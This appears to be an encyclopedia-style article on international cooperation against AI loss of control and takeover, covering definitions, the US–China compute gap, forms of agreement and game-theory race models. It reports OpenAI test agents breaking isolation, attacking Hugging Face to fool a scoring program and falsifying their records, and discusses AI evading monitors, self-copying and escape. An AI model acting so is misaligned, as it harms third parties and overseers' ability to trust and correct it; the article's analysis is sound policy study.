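# International cooperation to keep advanced AI under human control, and the argument that AI takeover threatens every state

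## What loss of control means and what kinds of agreement states can make

International cooperation on AI control is the attempt by governments to agree on measures that keep advanced AI systems answerable to people. The worry behind it is that a company or government will build an AI system it cannot correct or switch off, and that the damage will spread beyond its own country. Many researchers, heads of AI companies and officials argue that if such a system would harm every state, then every state has a selfish reason to help prevent it, including the United States and China, which compete over AI in most other respects. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on the subject puts this shared-threat argument in these words: "This isn't about one country gaining advantage over another".

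The argument is of practical use only if rival states share an interest in keeping AI under human control and can act on it in time. That shared interest would help little if, for example, states needed fifteen years to reach an agreement and the danger arrived in five.

### Loss of control and AI takeover

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot reliably correct or stop them. AI takeover is the extreme case, in which AI systems permanently take away humanity's power to decide its own future. A takeover need not kill anyone. People could go on living comfortably but no longer decide anything important. Most conceivable losses of control are far less severe. If an AI agent copied itself onto rented servers and its developer needed a month to find and shut down the copies, that would be a loss of control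 but not a takeover.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions of loss of control in laws, policy papers and research and found no consensus. The most important difference for diplomacy is whether control can be regained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large international group of experts, reserves the term for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could be temporary. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still and covers any case where a system "operates beyond the scope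 intended by human designers or operators".

The definition affects whether an agreement would work. If two governments promised to tell each other about every loss of control, they would exchange thousands of notices under the Senate bill's wording, since chatbots stray beyond their intended scope every day. If the wording required irreversibility, the first notice would come when little could still be done. A usable definition has to fall somewhere in between, and Stix and colleagues offer a candidate. They sorted twelve scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence, using economic damage as a rough proxy for both, and arrived at three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.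 They acknowledge that the boundaries are inexact, and they set aside human disempowerment as too uncertain to classify, so a takeover that people survive has no clear place on their scale.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions that would all have to hold for people to lose control of an AI system. The system needs the ability to undermine control, for example by deceiving its overseers, disabling monitoring or copying itself. It needs a propensity to use that ability. And people must have deployed it with enough access and permissions to do harm; a system that manages cloud servers has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks. The propensity can arise without anyone intending harm. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.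 The agent was competent but had learned the wrong goal. Researchers call such a mismatch between a system's goals and its developers' intentions misalignment.

People can also lose control of AI without any system resisting its overseers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes control that people cede passively as AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adds cases where many AI systems interact faster than any supervisor can follow and drain a financial market or an energy supply before anyone intervenes. Such a runaway interaction calls for something like a circuit breaker, while a system that works against its overseers calls for a response that can escalate. The argument that AI takeover threatens every state is mostly about systems that work against their overseers.

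Experts disagree sharply about how likely loss of control is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control in the demanding sense. The report came out before July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and attacked outside services.

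### What loss of control is not

When a criminal gets a chatbot to write malware, the chatbot is doing what its user asked. This is misuse, and the remedies for it (policing, refusals built into the model, limits on access) are designed for cases where a human is giving the orders. Misuse and loss of control can overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* rightly counts the deliberate release of highly autonomous AI as one path to loss of control, because a person who misuses AI in this way may release a system that nobody can stop.

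Ordinary software also does things its owners never wanted, as when a payroll program miscalculates or a chatbot invents a court case. These failures are not loss of control, because the owner can switch the program off and repair it, and the program does nothing to prevent this. The distinction doesn't depend on the size of the damage. A faulty update that grounds an airline for a day is a very expensive accident, but the airline's engineers are in control throughout.

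The confusion that most harms political debate is between loss of control and the seizure of power by people whose AI obeys them. A general, a president or a company's management might use loyal AI systems to dominate everyone else, and for an ordinary citizen the result could be about as bad as AI takeover. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, lists such "power concentration" separately from loss of control, and the distinction is essential for relations between states. If AI stays obedient, its owner wins, so a government that fears a rival's obedient AI has a reason to race. But if a government expects that even whoever finishes first will lose control, it has a reason to hold back and to want its rival to do the same. The same officials can hold both fears at once, which is much of why the subject is hard.

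### Who builds frontier AI, and with what

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Three US companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make nearly all of them. According to the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its capabilities index from 2023 to about the end of 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven.

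Measurements from late 2026 vary widely. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked at models whose weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) anyone can download. On 3 December the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in cyberattack and defence skills for the Chinese model GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on that scale. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that the gap may reach as much as nine months. The state-owned newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the difference in performance at around 3 per cent in October, the smallest on record.

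Estimates of the American lead vary partly because they rely on different tests. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a Chinese commentary on the rankings of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, 祁 (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked twelfth, with 47 points to the leader's 65. It had ranked fourth on the previous version of the index, before the firm added more real software engineering, scientific research tasks and unpublished questions. 祁 thinks the new tests are fairer because they reward long, difficult work, and concludes that the American lead widened in the second half of 2026. A range of three to nine months seems about as exact as the evidence allows, and it excludes whatever companies have built but not released. With a lead of that size, Americans can believe they will stay ahead but still fear that any pause would lose it.

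The American and Chinese AI industries also differ in structure. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts the three American leaders with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written for a commission that advises the US Congress, found that most Chinese developers publish their models' weights. By March 2026, other people had built more than 100,000 variants on Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and no agreement between governments can recall those copies, so any limit would have to apply to future models.

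Building a frontier model takes chips, data centres to house them, electricity to run them, and researchers. Compute is the usual word for the computing power that the chips supply. It is unevenly spread:

- One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Chips of Nvidia's design supply over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute.
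- The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, by Stanford HAI's count, and they use more energy than those of any other region.
- Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates.
- The United States acquired 78 per cent of the AI compute added in the first half of 2026, while China has about 10 per cent. Counted in chips, China's share is nearer 18 per cent, but many of its chips are weaker models. These are Epoch AI figures too, which 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reported for a Taiwanese news service.

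The shortage shows in company budgets. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Chinese models are only months behind while using a fraction of the compute, which is a credit to their engineers and shows that progress depends on more than chips. Most ideas for inspection still start with chips, because they are physical, expensive and made in very few factories.

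People who worry about losing control of AI see the timing as urgent because AI may replace the researchers who develop it. Automated AI R&D is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, abilities that would have taken years to develop might arrive in months, with fewer people watching at each step. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberate pacing, which means limiting the speed of improvement so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic estimate full automation by 2028, and in a simple forecast by the testing organisation METR, AI does over 99 per cent of AI R&D tasks by 2032. It is less clear whether partial automation has already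 sped up general progress. Anthropic's own measurements put its recent Mythos models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's showed no speed-up as of August 2026. IFP, which examined the employees' case, allows that full automation might only maintain the present pace if data run short or if gains in checkable fields such as mathematics do not carry over to messier work. It recommends preparing anyway, since governments could not improvise a sensible response once the acceleration had begun.

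### Forms of agreement, from weak to strong

"Cooperation" covers anything from a meeting to a corps of inspectors.

| Form | What governments do | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Officials or scientists meet and explain their worries and policies | Time, and some candour |
| Incident hotline | Each side warns the other of a dangerous AI event through a channel that already exists | Secrecy about its own failures |
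| Political declaration | Leaders publish common aims or promises without legal force | Reputation, if they break their word |
| Common technical standards | Experts settle how to test models, secure weights or report incidents | Freedom to choose their own methods |
| Joint research | Scientists from both sides work on safety problems and share results | Knowledge that a rival might put to other uses |
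| Binding treaty | States accept legal duties, such as a ceiling on the compute for one model | The right to do what the treaty forbids |
| International agency with powers of inspection | A permanent staff visits sites, checks records and reports breaches | Privacy of data centres and laboratories |

The order is rough. For instance, a strict testing standard that companies must follow is more demanding than a small research project on old models. Governments can also combine forms, using the weakest to prepare for stronger ones. IFP, for example, wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing, under way in 2026, to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification methods, which check compliance without relying on trust.

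The most important distinction in the table is between commitments that are legally binding and those that are not. A treaty is a binding written agreement between states. Negotiators usually agree on the text first, and governments then sign it. Signing normally signals an intention to join. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but it does not yet have to meet the treaty's obligations. A state formally accepts those obligations by ratifying the treaty, generally after approval at home, which in the United States requires two thirds of the senators present. The treaty binds its parties once it enters into force, and a treaty among many countries commonly requires a set number of ratifications before that happens.

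These stages can be decades apart. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and can enter into force only after 44 named states ratify it. The United States and China signed that year but have not ratified it, and the treaty is still not in force.

Legal force also differs from enforcement. No world police force compels states to keep a treaty, though the other parties can protest, retaliate or suspend their own obligations. A binding treaty may also lack a way to check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 binds its parties but has no inspectorate, whereas two governments could admit each other's inspectors under a non-binding arrangement. Non-binding commitments are quicker to make because they need no ratification, and governments can revise them as the technology changes. A joint statement by two presidents takes political effect on the day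 they publish it, but it can lapse as soon as one of them leaves office.

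## The argument that AI takeover would threaten every state

The shared-threat argument does not depend on goodwill between governments. It has four premises:

1. Leading developers may soon build AI systems able to escape human control.
2. If one such system did escape, every state would suffer, including the builder's own.
3. No state can protect itself by winning the race to build such systems, or by holding back alone.
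4. Joint action would cost each state less than the harm it averts.

If all four are true, each state has a selfish reason to cooperate, even with a rival it would otherwise like to beat. If only some are true, there may still be a danger, but the reason to cooperate weakens or disappears.

### How near the danger is

The best evidence that developers can lose control of their systems is an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, using thousands of agents, which are running copies of a model that each work on their own task. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. In less than a week they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents compromised parts of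 Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another safety group, Redwood Research, spend six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test. A flaw in the test had made some agents' tasks impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the scoring program, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. From some 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, METR found that they recognised the attack as outside their assignment and joined in anyway, whereas Fortune (2026) had suggested in July that the models may not have regarded any of this as cheating. Some agents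 risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Others worked on falsifying the records of what they had done, and about 7 per cent of the records contained false entries, all small.

OpenAI chose the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information, and the investigators had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. In a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents under investigation only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scoring program. An unreleased model did most of the work. Greenblatt also mentions that agents had been exchanging unauthorised messages during training since May and that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, both of which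 lay outside the inquiry.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, treats the incident as a warning to the whole industry, though he grants that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He fears that within six to twelve months, a group of more capable agents with the same disposition could take over the entire internet through a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He says that milder incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and proposes a three-step plan for slowing the growth of capabilities. Amodei competes with OpenAI, so he has some interest in seeing it embarrassed, but his plan would slow Anthropic too.

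Others think the episode shows less. Tom's Hardware reported that security researchers asked whether it showed what the models could do or merely how badly OpenAI had guarded them. OpenAI says the test settings differed from those it uses for its products. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the models' ability should not have surprised anyone who followed the benchmarks, though it considers their choice to attack very important.

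The complaint about OpenAI's safeguards does little to refute the first premise, because that premise is about what developers may let happen, and some developers will be careless. A better reason to doubt it is that this incident fell far short of a takeover. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and their activity subsided as their runs ended. They would have needed much longer-lasting aims and more skill to keep people from regaining control.

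The political scientist James Fearon raises a more general objection, asking how anyone can constructively define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, we cannot conceive of. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Before modern medicine, people could hardly have imagined viruses, yet biological warfare is a real risk. The reply is fair, but it only keeps the possibility of such a threat open and doesn't help estimate when it might arise.

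Surveys of experts don't settle the timing either. The best-known is AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. People who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer of about 50 per cent to a nearly identical question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the researchers' survey questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four different wordings produced similar results, with a median of 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the other.

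A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential threats were not their main concern. This is compatible with the earlier result, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here.

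Two later surveys bear less directly on takeover. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They judged that, if matters went on as they were, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. However, a loss of 100 billion dollars counted as catastrophic, so most of these outcomes would be nothing like a takeover. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. People may favour that policy for many reasons besides fear of a takeover.

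In September 2026 a leading Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 per cent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

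None of these figures is a measurement. The 5 per cent estimate is three years old and has no time frame, so it does little to help a diplomat decide how quickly to act. But the premise claims only that developers may soon build such systems. That claim has been hard to dismiss since July 2026, and a government can take the risk of losing its own country seriously even if the probability is well below one half.

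### Whether the harm would reach every state

An AI system that escaped from an American laboratory could harm both China and the United States without being hostile to either. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and power and with nobody able to switch the system off. Rendall and colleagues therefore worry most about harm as a by-product, for example if a superintelligence consumed resources that people need. Such a system would have no reason to spare the country that built it. Some philosophers hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would arrive at impartial moral values and act on them, but this theory is contested, and a country would be unwise to risk its survival on it.

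A second answer starts from the racers' own beliefs. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) begins with the case for an American crash programme, which assumes that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage over all others. If so, the system could overpower the armed forces of any great power, including its builder's. Someone who wants superintelligence for that advantage can't also treat losing control of it as a local accident. The argument is a good one, but it works only against people who expect a decisive advantage, not against those who expect AI to strengthen armies gradually, as electricity did.

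The claim that every state would suffer is often false for incidents short of a takeover. In July 2026 an American company's models attacked Hugging Face, another American company. Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because of their safety restrictions, and then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai in Beijing. A Chinese official could reasonably have concluded that the incident benefited China, because it embarrassed an American laboratory and showed that a Chinese model was useful. More destructive incidents could affect states just as unevenly. The network of hijacked computers that Amodei describes would do most damage where banks, hospitals and factories depend most on the internet, and a less exposed state might become stronger relative to others.

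An escaped system might even exploit the rivalry. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor, who imagined an AI sending copies of its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain", promising to help them dominate the world. A government that received such an offer would not see itself as a victim alongside its rivals, and might learn too late that it was.

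So the second premise describes the end of a takeover better than its beginning. All states would lose if a takeover succeeded, but each could gain or lose separately before then. They could still come together early, because when a system first escapes, nobody will know how serious the trouble will become.

### Whether the leader could keep itself safe

Many people who accept the danger think the answer is to win the AI race. They argue that a careful leader is safer than a careless one, and that a state with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to work on safety, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Anthropic likewise holds that democracies must lead in AI.

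The objection has force, because if somebody is going to build superintelligence, it matters who does. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose a race, illustrate this with an example. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it, so building carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one. China would then either lose control or dominate the United States. A government that puts its own survival first regards these outcomes as equally bad, so it would choose to build because the risk is lower.

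In this simplified setting, a government builds whenever *p*, the risk of losing control of its own system, is smaller than *q*, the chance that a rival builds one if the government abstains. If the government could be confident that the rival would hold back too, and *q* fell to 5 per cent, the same selfish calculation would favour restraint for any *p* above 5 per cent. This is the simplest form of the argument for cooperation. The example also shows that fear of extinction doesn't by itself make a state hold back.

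This reasoning depends heavily on treating defeat as equally bad as extinction. Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the first atomic bomb, thought extinction was worse. When it seemed possible that the first test would ignite the atmosphere, he said he would rather accept Nazi slavery than risk ending mankind. A government that agreed with him would tolerate a larger *q* before building.

A lead might also be too short to use. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, well spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The American lead over China is between three and nine months, so the United States could spend all of it on alignment and still fall short. It might also lose that lead, because Chinese spies could steal the model weights. Katzke and Futerman argue that if spies succeed, the rival keeps up, and if they fail, the rival may attack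 the project before it is finished. They add that a decisive advantage would require very rapid improvement in AI, which leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling it. Racing therefore raises *p*, which their example holds fixed at 10 per cent.

Rendall and colleagues question whether the leader would be careful at all. They find little sign that the Trump administration worries about whether a superintelligence would have the right goals, and point out that an American monopoly could serve a dictator at home. These objections concern one government and one plan, and a different administration might do better, though it would have the same few months.

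Holding back alone also fails because the most cautious developers drop out and leave the least cautious to decide what happens, an effect known as the unilateralist's curse. A 2020 study counted 72 research programmes in 37 countries aimed at human-level AI. Most of them will never be near the frontier, but a single incautious one that gets there is enough to create the danger.

The third premise goes too far if it implies that a state acting alone makes no difference. A laboratory that isolates its test agents properly is less likely to lose control of them, whatever happens in China. Rendall and colleagues are right to recommend unilateral safety measures alongside cooperation. But no state can ensure on its own that somebody else's system stays under control.

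### Who would pay for restraint

The losses from slowing AI development look trivial compared with human extinction. But governments would bear those losses early and with certainty, in return for reducing a risk that nobody can measure.

Different kinds of limits on AI would burden the United States and China differently, so each country could accept one kind but would regard another as surrender. A ceiling on the capability of new models would stop American companies first, while Chinese companies could continue until they reached it. A freeze on new data centres would hold China back more, leaving it with about a tenth of the world's compute.

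Within each country, developers and their investors would lose income in a slowdown, and some patients would wait longer for treatment. Amodei, who wants to slow down, says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Countries with no frontier AI companies would also wait longer for the benefits, and would probably have no part in the negotiations.

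Those who favour restraint reply that it can be narrow. Amodei says that the pacing he proposes would not halt training, and that progress would still seem fast. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without trying to build superintelligence. If they are right, most of the economic gains would remain. But the two proposals differ in how much AI development they would restrict, and superintelligence is harder to separate from useful AI in practice than in theory, because the same data-centre chips serve both.

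Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. For officials who think that way, restraint that leaves the rival ahead is as bad as the catastrophe, so the fourth premise is false. The premise holds for governments that expect the other side to accept comparable limits and believe they could survive a weaker position in the world.

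### Aliens, asteroids, pandemics and an AI that obeys

Advocates of cooperation sometimes cite a conversation between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. At their Geneva summit in November 1985, the two men went for a walk with only their interpreters. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Reagan and Gorbachev Agreed to Pause the Cold War*, Gorbachev said in a 2009 interview that Reagan had asked him whether they could set their differences aside if aliens invaded. In We Are The Mighty's version, Reagan asked "Would you help us?", Gorbachev answered "No doubt about it", and Reagan said that America would do the same.

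That account is one man's memory after 24 years. A record from the time supports the idea, but not the exchange of promises. The Reagan Library's *Geneva Meeting Memoranda of Conversation* (2026) contains the American note of the dinner on 19 November, at which Reagan repeated what he had just told the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. If people learned that an alien life form was approaching on Halley's Comet to attack the Earth, he said, "that knowledge would unite all the peoples of the world".

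Perhaps an alien threat would unite rival states, but unlike aliens, AI is something people build, earn money from and hope to command. Reagan and Gorbachev also already shared a threat. That morning Reagan had told Gorbachev that their countries were the only ones that could start a third world war, and both knew that neither would survive it. Their countries still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Reagan's explanation was that countries arm because they mistrust each other.

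The same morning's record has a less famous and more useful example. Gorbachev passed on a warning from Soviet scientists, who gave a two-thirds probability of a magnitude 7 to 7.5 earthquake in the area of California and Nevada within three years, and offered to share the details. Sharing this with a rival gave away nothing of military value. Warnings about escaped AI agents might give away almost as little, provided they did not reveal how the models worked.

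A large asteroid comes closest to a pure common threat, but a smaller one would endanger only some states. In early 2025 astronomers briefly gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 3 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further observations ruled it out. It was big enough to wreck a city, but the possible impact sites ran from the eastern Pacific across Africa to South Asia, outside the territory of the United States and China. An asteroid ten kilometres wide would threaten everyone. The effects of losing control of AI could likewise range from local incidents to a takeover that harms every state.

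Pandemics are a closer match, because they can start in one country and spread to others, and people can make them worse. Countries have a mixed record of cooperating against disease. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War. But during Covid-19, officials in Wuhan suppressed early warnings, governments blocked exports of masks, and rich countries bought up the first vaccines. The United States and China blamed each other despite the shared threat. A country where an outbreak starts has a reason to keep quiet about it, and a country whose laboratory has lost control of a model would have the same reason.

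The shared-threat argument fails for an AI that stays loyal to one government, because that government would benefit. Even its citizens may lose, since Katzke and Futerman expect the few people controlling the AI to have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. Rival states may still want an agreement, but out of fear of each other rather than of AI takeover.

The difference between a rogue AI and one that obeys a rival state affects what governments should agree on. A verified limit on AI capabilities would help against both dangers by preventing either system from being built. Joint research on making AI obey its developers helps against a rogue AI but may increase the danger from a rival's AI. A government that fears a superintelligence loyal to China or the United States more than a rogue one has grounds to sign the limit and refuse the research.

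### Who makes the argument, and who rejects it

Chinese and Western scientists have made the argument together. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, have included Yoshua Bengio from Canada, Stuart Russell from the University of California, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from China. In a statement from Venice in September 2024, participants warned that loss of human control could be catastrophic for all of humanity and called AI safety a global public good.

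The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, similarly calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. This fits the shared-threat argument but commits China to very little of it. Chinese officials also use "controllable" for AI that says what the state permits, and a government can want control of its own systems without believing that it needs American help. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear to be racing for superintelligence, at least in public. If that is right, Beijing would give up less by promising not to race, though outsiders can learn little about a secret programme from public behaviour.

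In the United States, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to use their September dialogue to make room for keeping AI under human control despite their competition. Among a growing number of academic versions of the argument, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly concludes that nobody wins from the aggressive American approach, because it risks a conflict with China and undermines work on a global safety framework.

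President Trump rejects the third premise, claiming that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Aschenbrenner accepts that a superintelligence might escape but still wants the United States to build one first. Fearon doubts the premise about the danger itself, as do the many researchers who consider other AI problems more pressing than extinction.

Anthropic wants democracies to stay ahead in AI, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants them to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". He has no doubt that the danger is common to all, but he questions whether either side could tell if the other was keeping its word.

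## Why a common danger may not produce cooperation

Amodei doubts whether either side could tell if the other was keeping its word. That difficulty explains some failures to cooperate, but not all. Two governments could watch each other perfectly, agree that AI takeover would ruin them both, and still race to develop AI. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how this can happen, and a small model with invented numbers can illustrate it.

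### Three versions of the same race

Suppose two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each keeps what it has, which counts as 1. If only one races, its AI takes over with probability *p*, leaving both states with 0. Otherwise the racer gets 1.5 and the other state gets 0.5. If both race, neither gains on the other, so each expects 1 unless there is a takeover, which now has probability *q*. (In Katzke and Futerman's example, *q* was the chance that a rival builds a superintelligence, but here it is the risk of takeover.) Two hurried projects are more dangerous than one, so *q* is larger than *p*.

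Multiplying each prize by the chance that no takeover occurs gives what a state can expect:

| Risk of takeover | Racing alone | Holding back while the other races | Both racing | Both holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| *p* = 0.4, *q* = 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| *p* = 0.6, *q* = 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 1 |

At the lowest risk, a state does better by racing if its rival holds back (a payoff of 1.2 rather than 1) and also if its rival races (0.7 rather than 0.4). Both states therefore race and get 0.7 each, though each would get 1 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each state would gain by breaking it even if it were certain the other would keep it. An agreement would have to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty of more than 0.2 for racing alone.

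At the middle level of risk, racing alone brings only 0.9, so neither state wants to race if the other holds back. But a state that expects its rival to race will race too, because racing then brings 0.5 and holding back only 0.3. This is an assurance game, in which both states may hold back or both may race. With these numbers, a state should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. If the risks rose to *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.6, 38 per cent confidence would be enough, so fear can make up for some lack of trust.

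The danger alone deters both states only when the risk is highest. Each is then better off holding back whatever the other does, even without a treaty.

Whether states face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on the danger, *p*, and the lone racer's prize, *w*. A lone racer expects *w*(1 − *p*), while mutual restraint is worth 1, so a state has no reason to cheat when *w*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means *p* > 1 − 1/*w*. Above that threshold, the game is an assurance game. The threshold is 9 per cent for a prize of 1.1, 33 per cent for a prize of 1.5 and 67 per cent for a prize of 3. The more a government expects to gain from superintelligence, the more danger it will accept, so trying to frighten governments by telling them how powerful the technology will be could backfire.

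A threshold of one third is far above the median estimate of 5 per cent from AI researchers, but it depends on treating takeover as a modest loss. In the table, a state loses 1 from takeover and gains 0.5 from winning. If the loss were nine times the gain, the threshold would be 10 per cent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, presents a model in which the threshold depends only on how bad catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. At a ratio of 99 to 1, the threshold is 1 per cent. The essay replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that restraint makes sense only if the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". That would be right only for someone who thought catastrophe was no worse than winning was good.

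One reader of the essay raised the good objection that an ageing leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying and living more or less for ever. For that leader, the prize could be enormous even if it was modest for the country. The model does not account for this, because its decisions are made by a "state" rather than by people who age and leave office.

### Where the formal models part company

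Most recent models contain some version of this threshold. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, considers two countries pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a normal or an accelerated pace, and exactly one comes first. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost. A country's expected gain from accelerating is the increase in its chance of coming first, multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when the shared cost is smaller than this gain. If accelerating raises a country's chance from 50 to 70 per cent, and coming first is worth 10 more than coming second, the gain is 2, and any shared cost above 2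 makes cooperation stable.

Under this formula, the incentive to race depends partly on the value of second place. A country has little reason to hurry if it expects to buy or copy the winner's AI soon afterwards, but strong reason if it expects to be subjugated. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that states care more about relative capability than absolute safety, because defeat by a rival feels immediate while misalignment lies in the future. If governments think this way, better evidence about takeover will persuade them only slowly.

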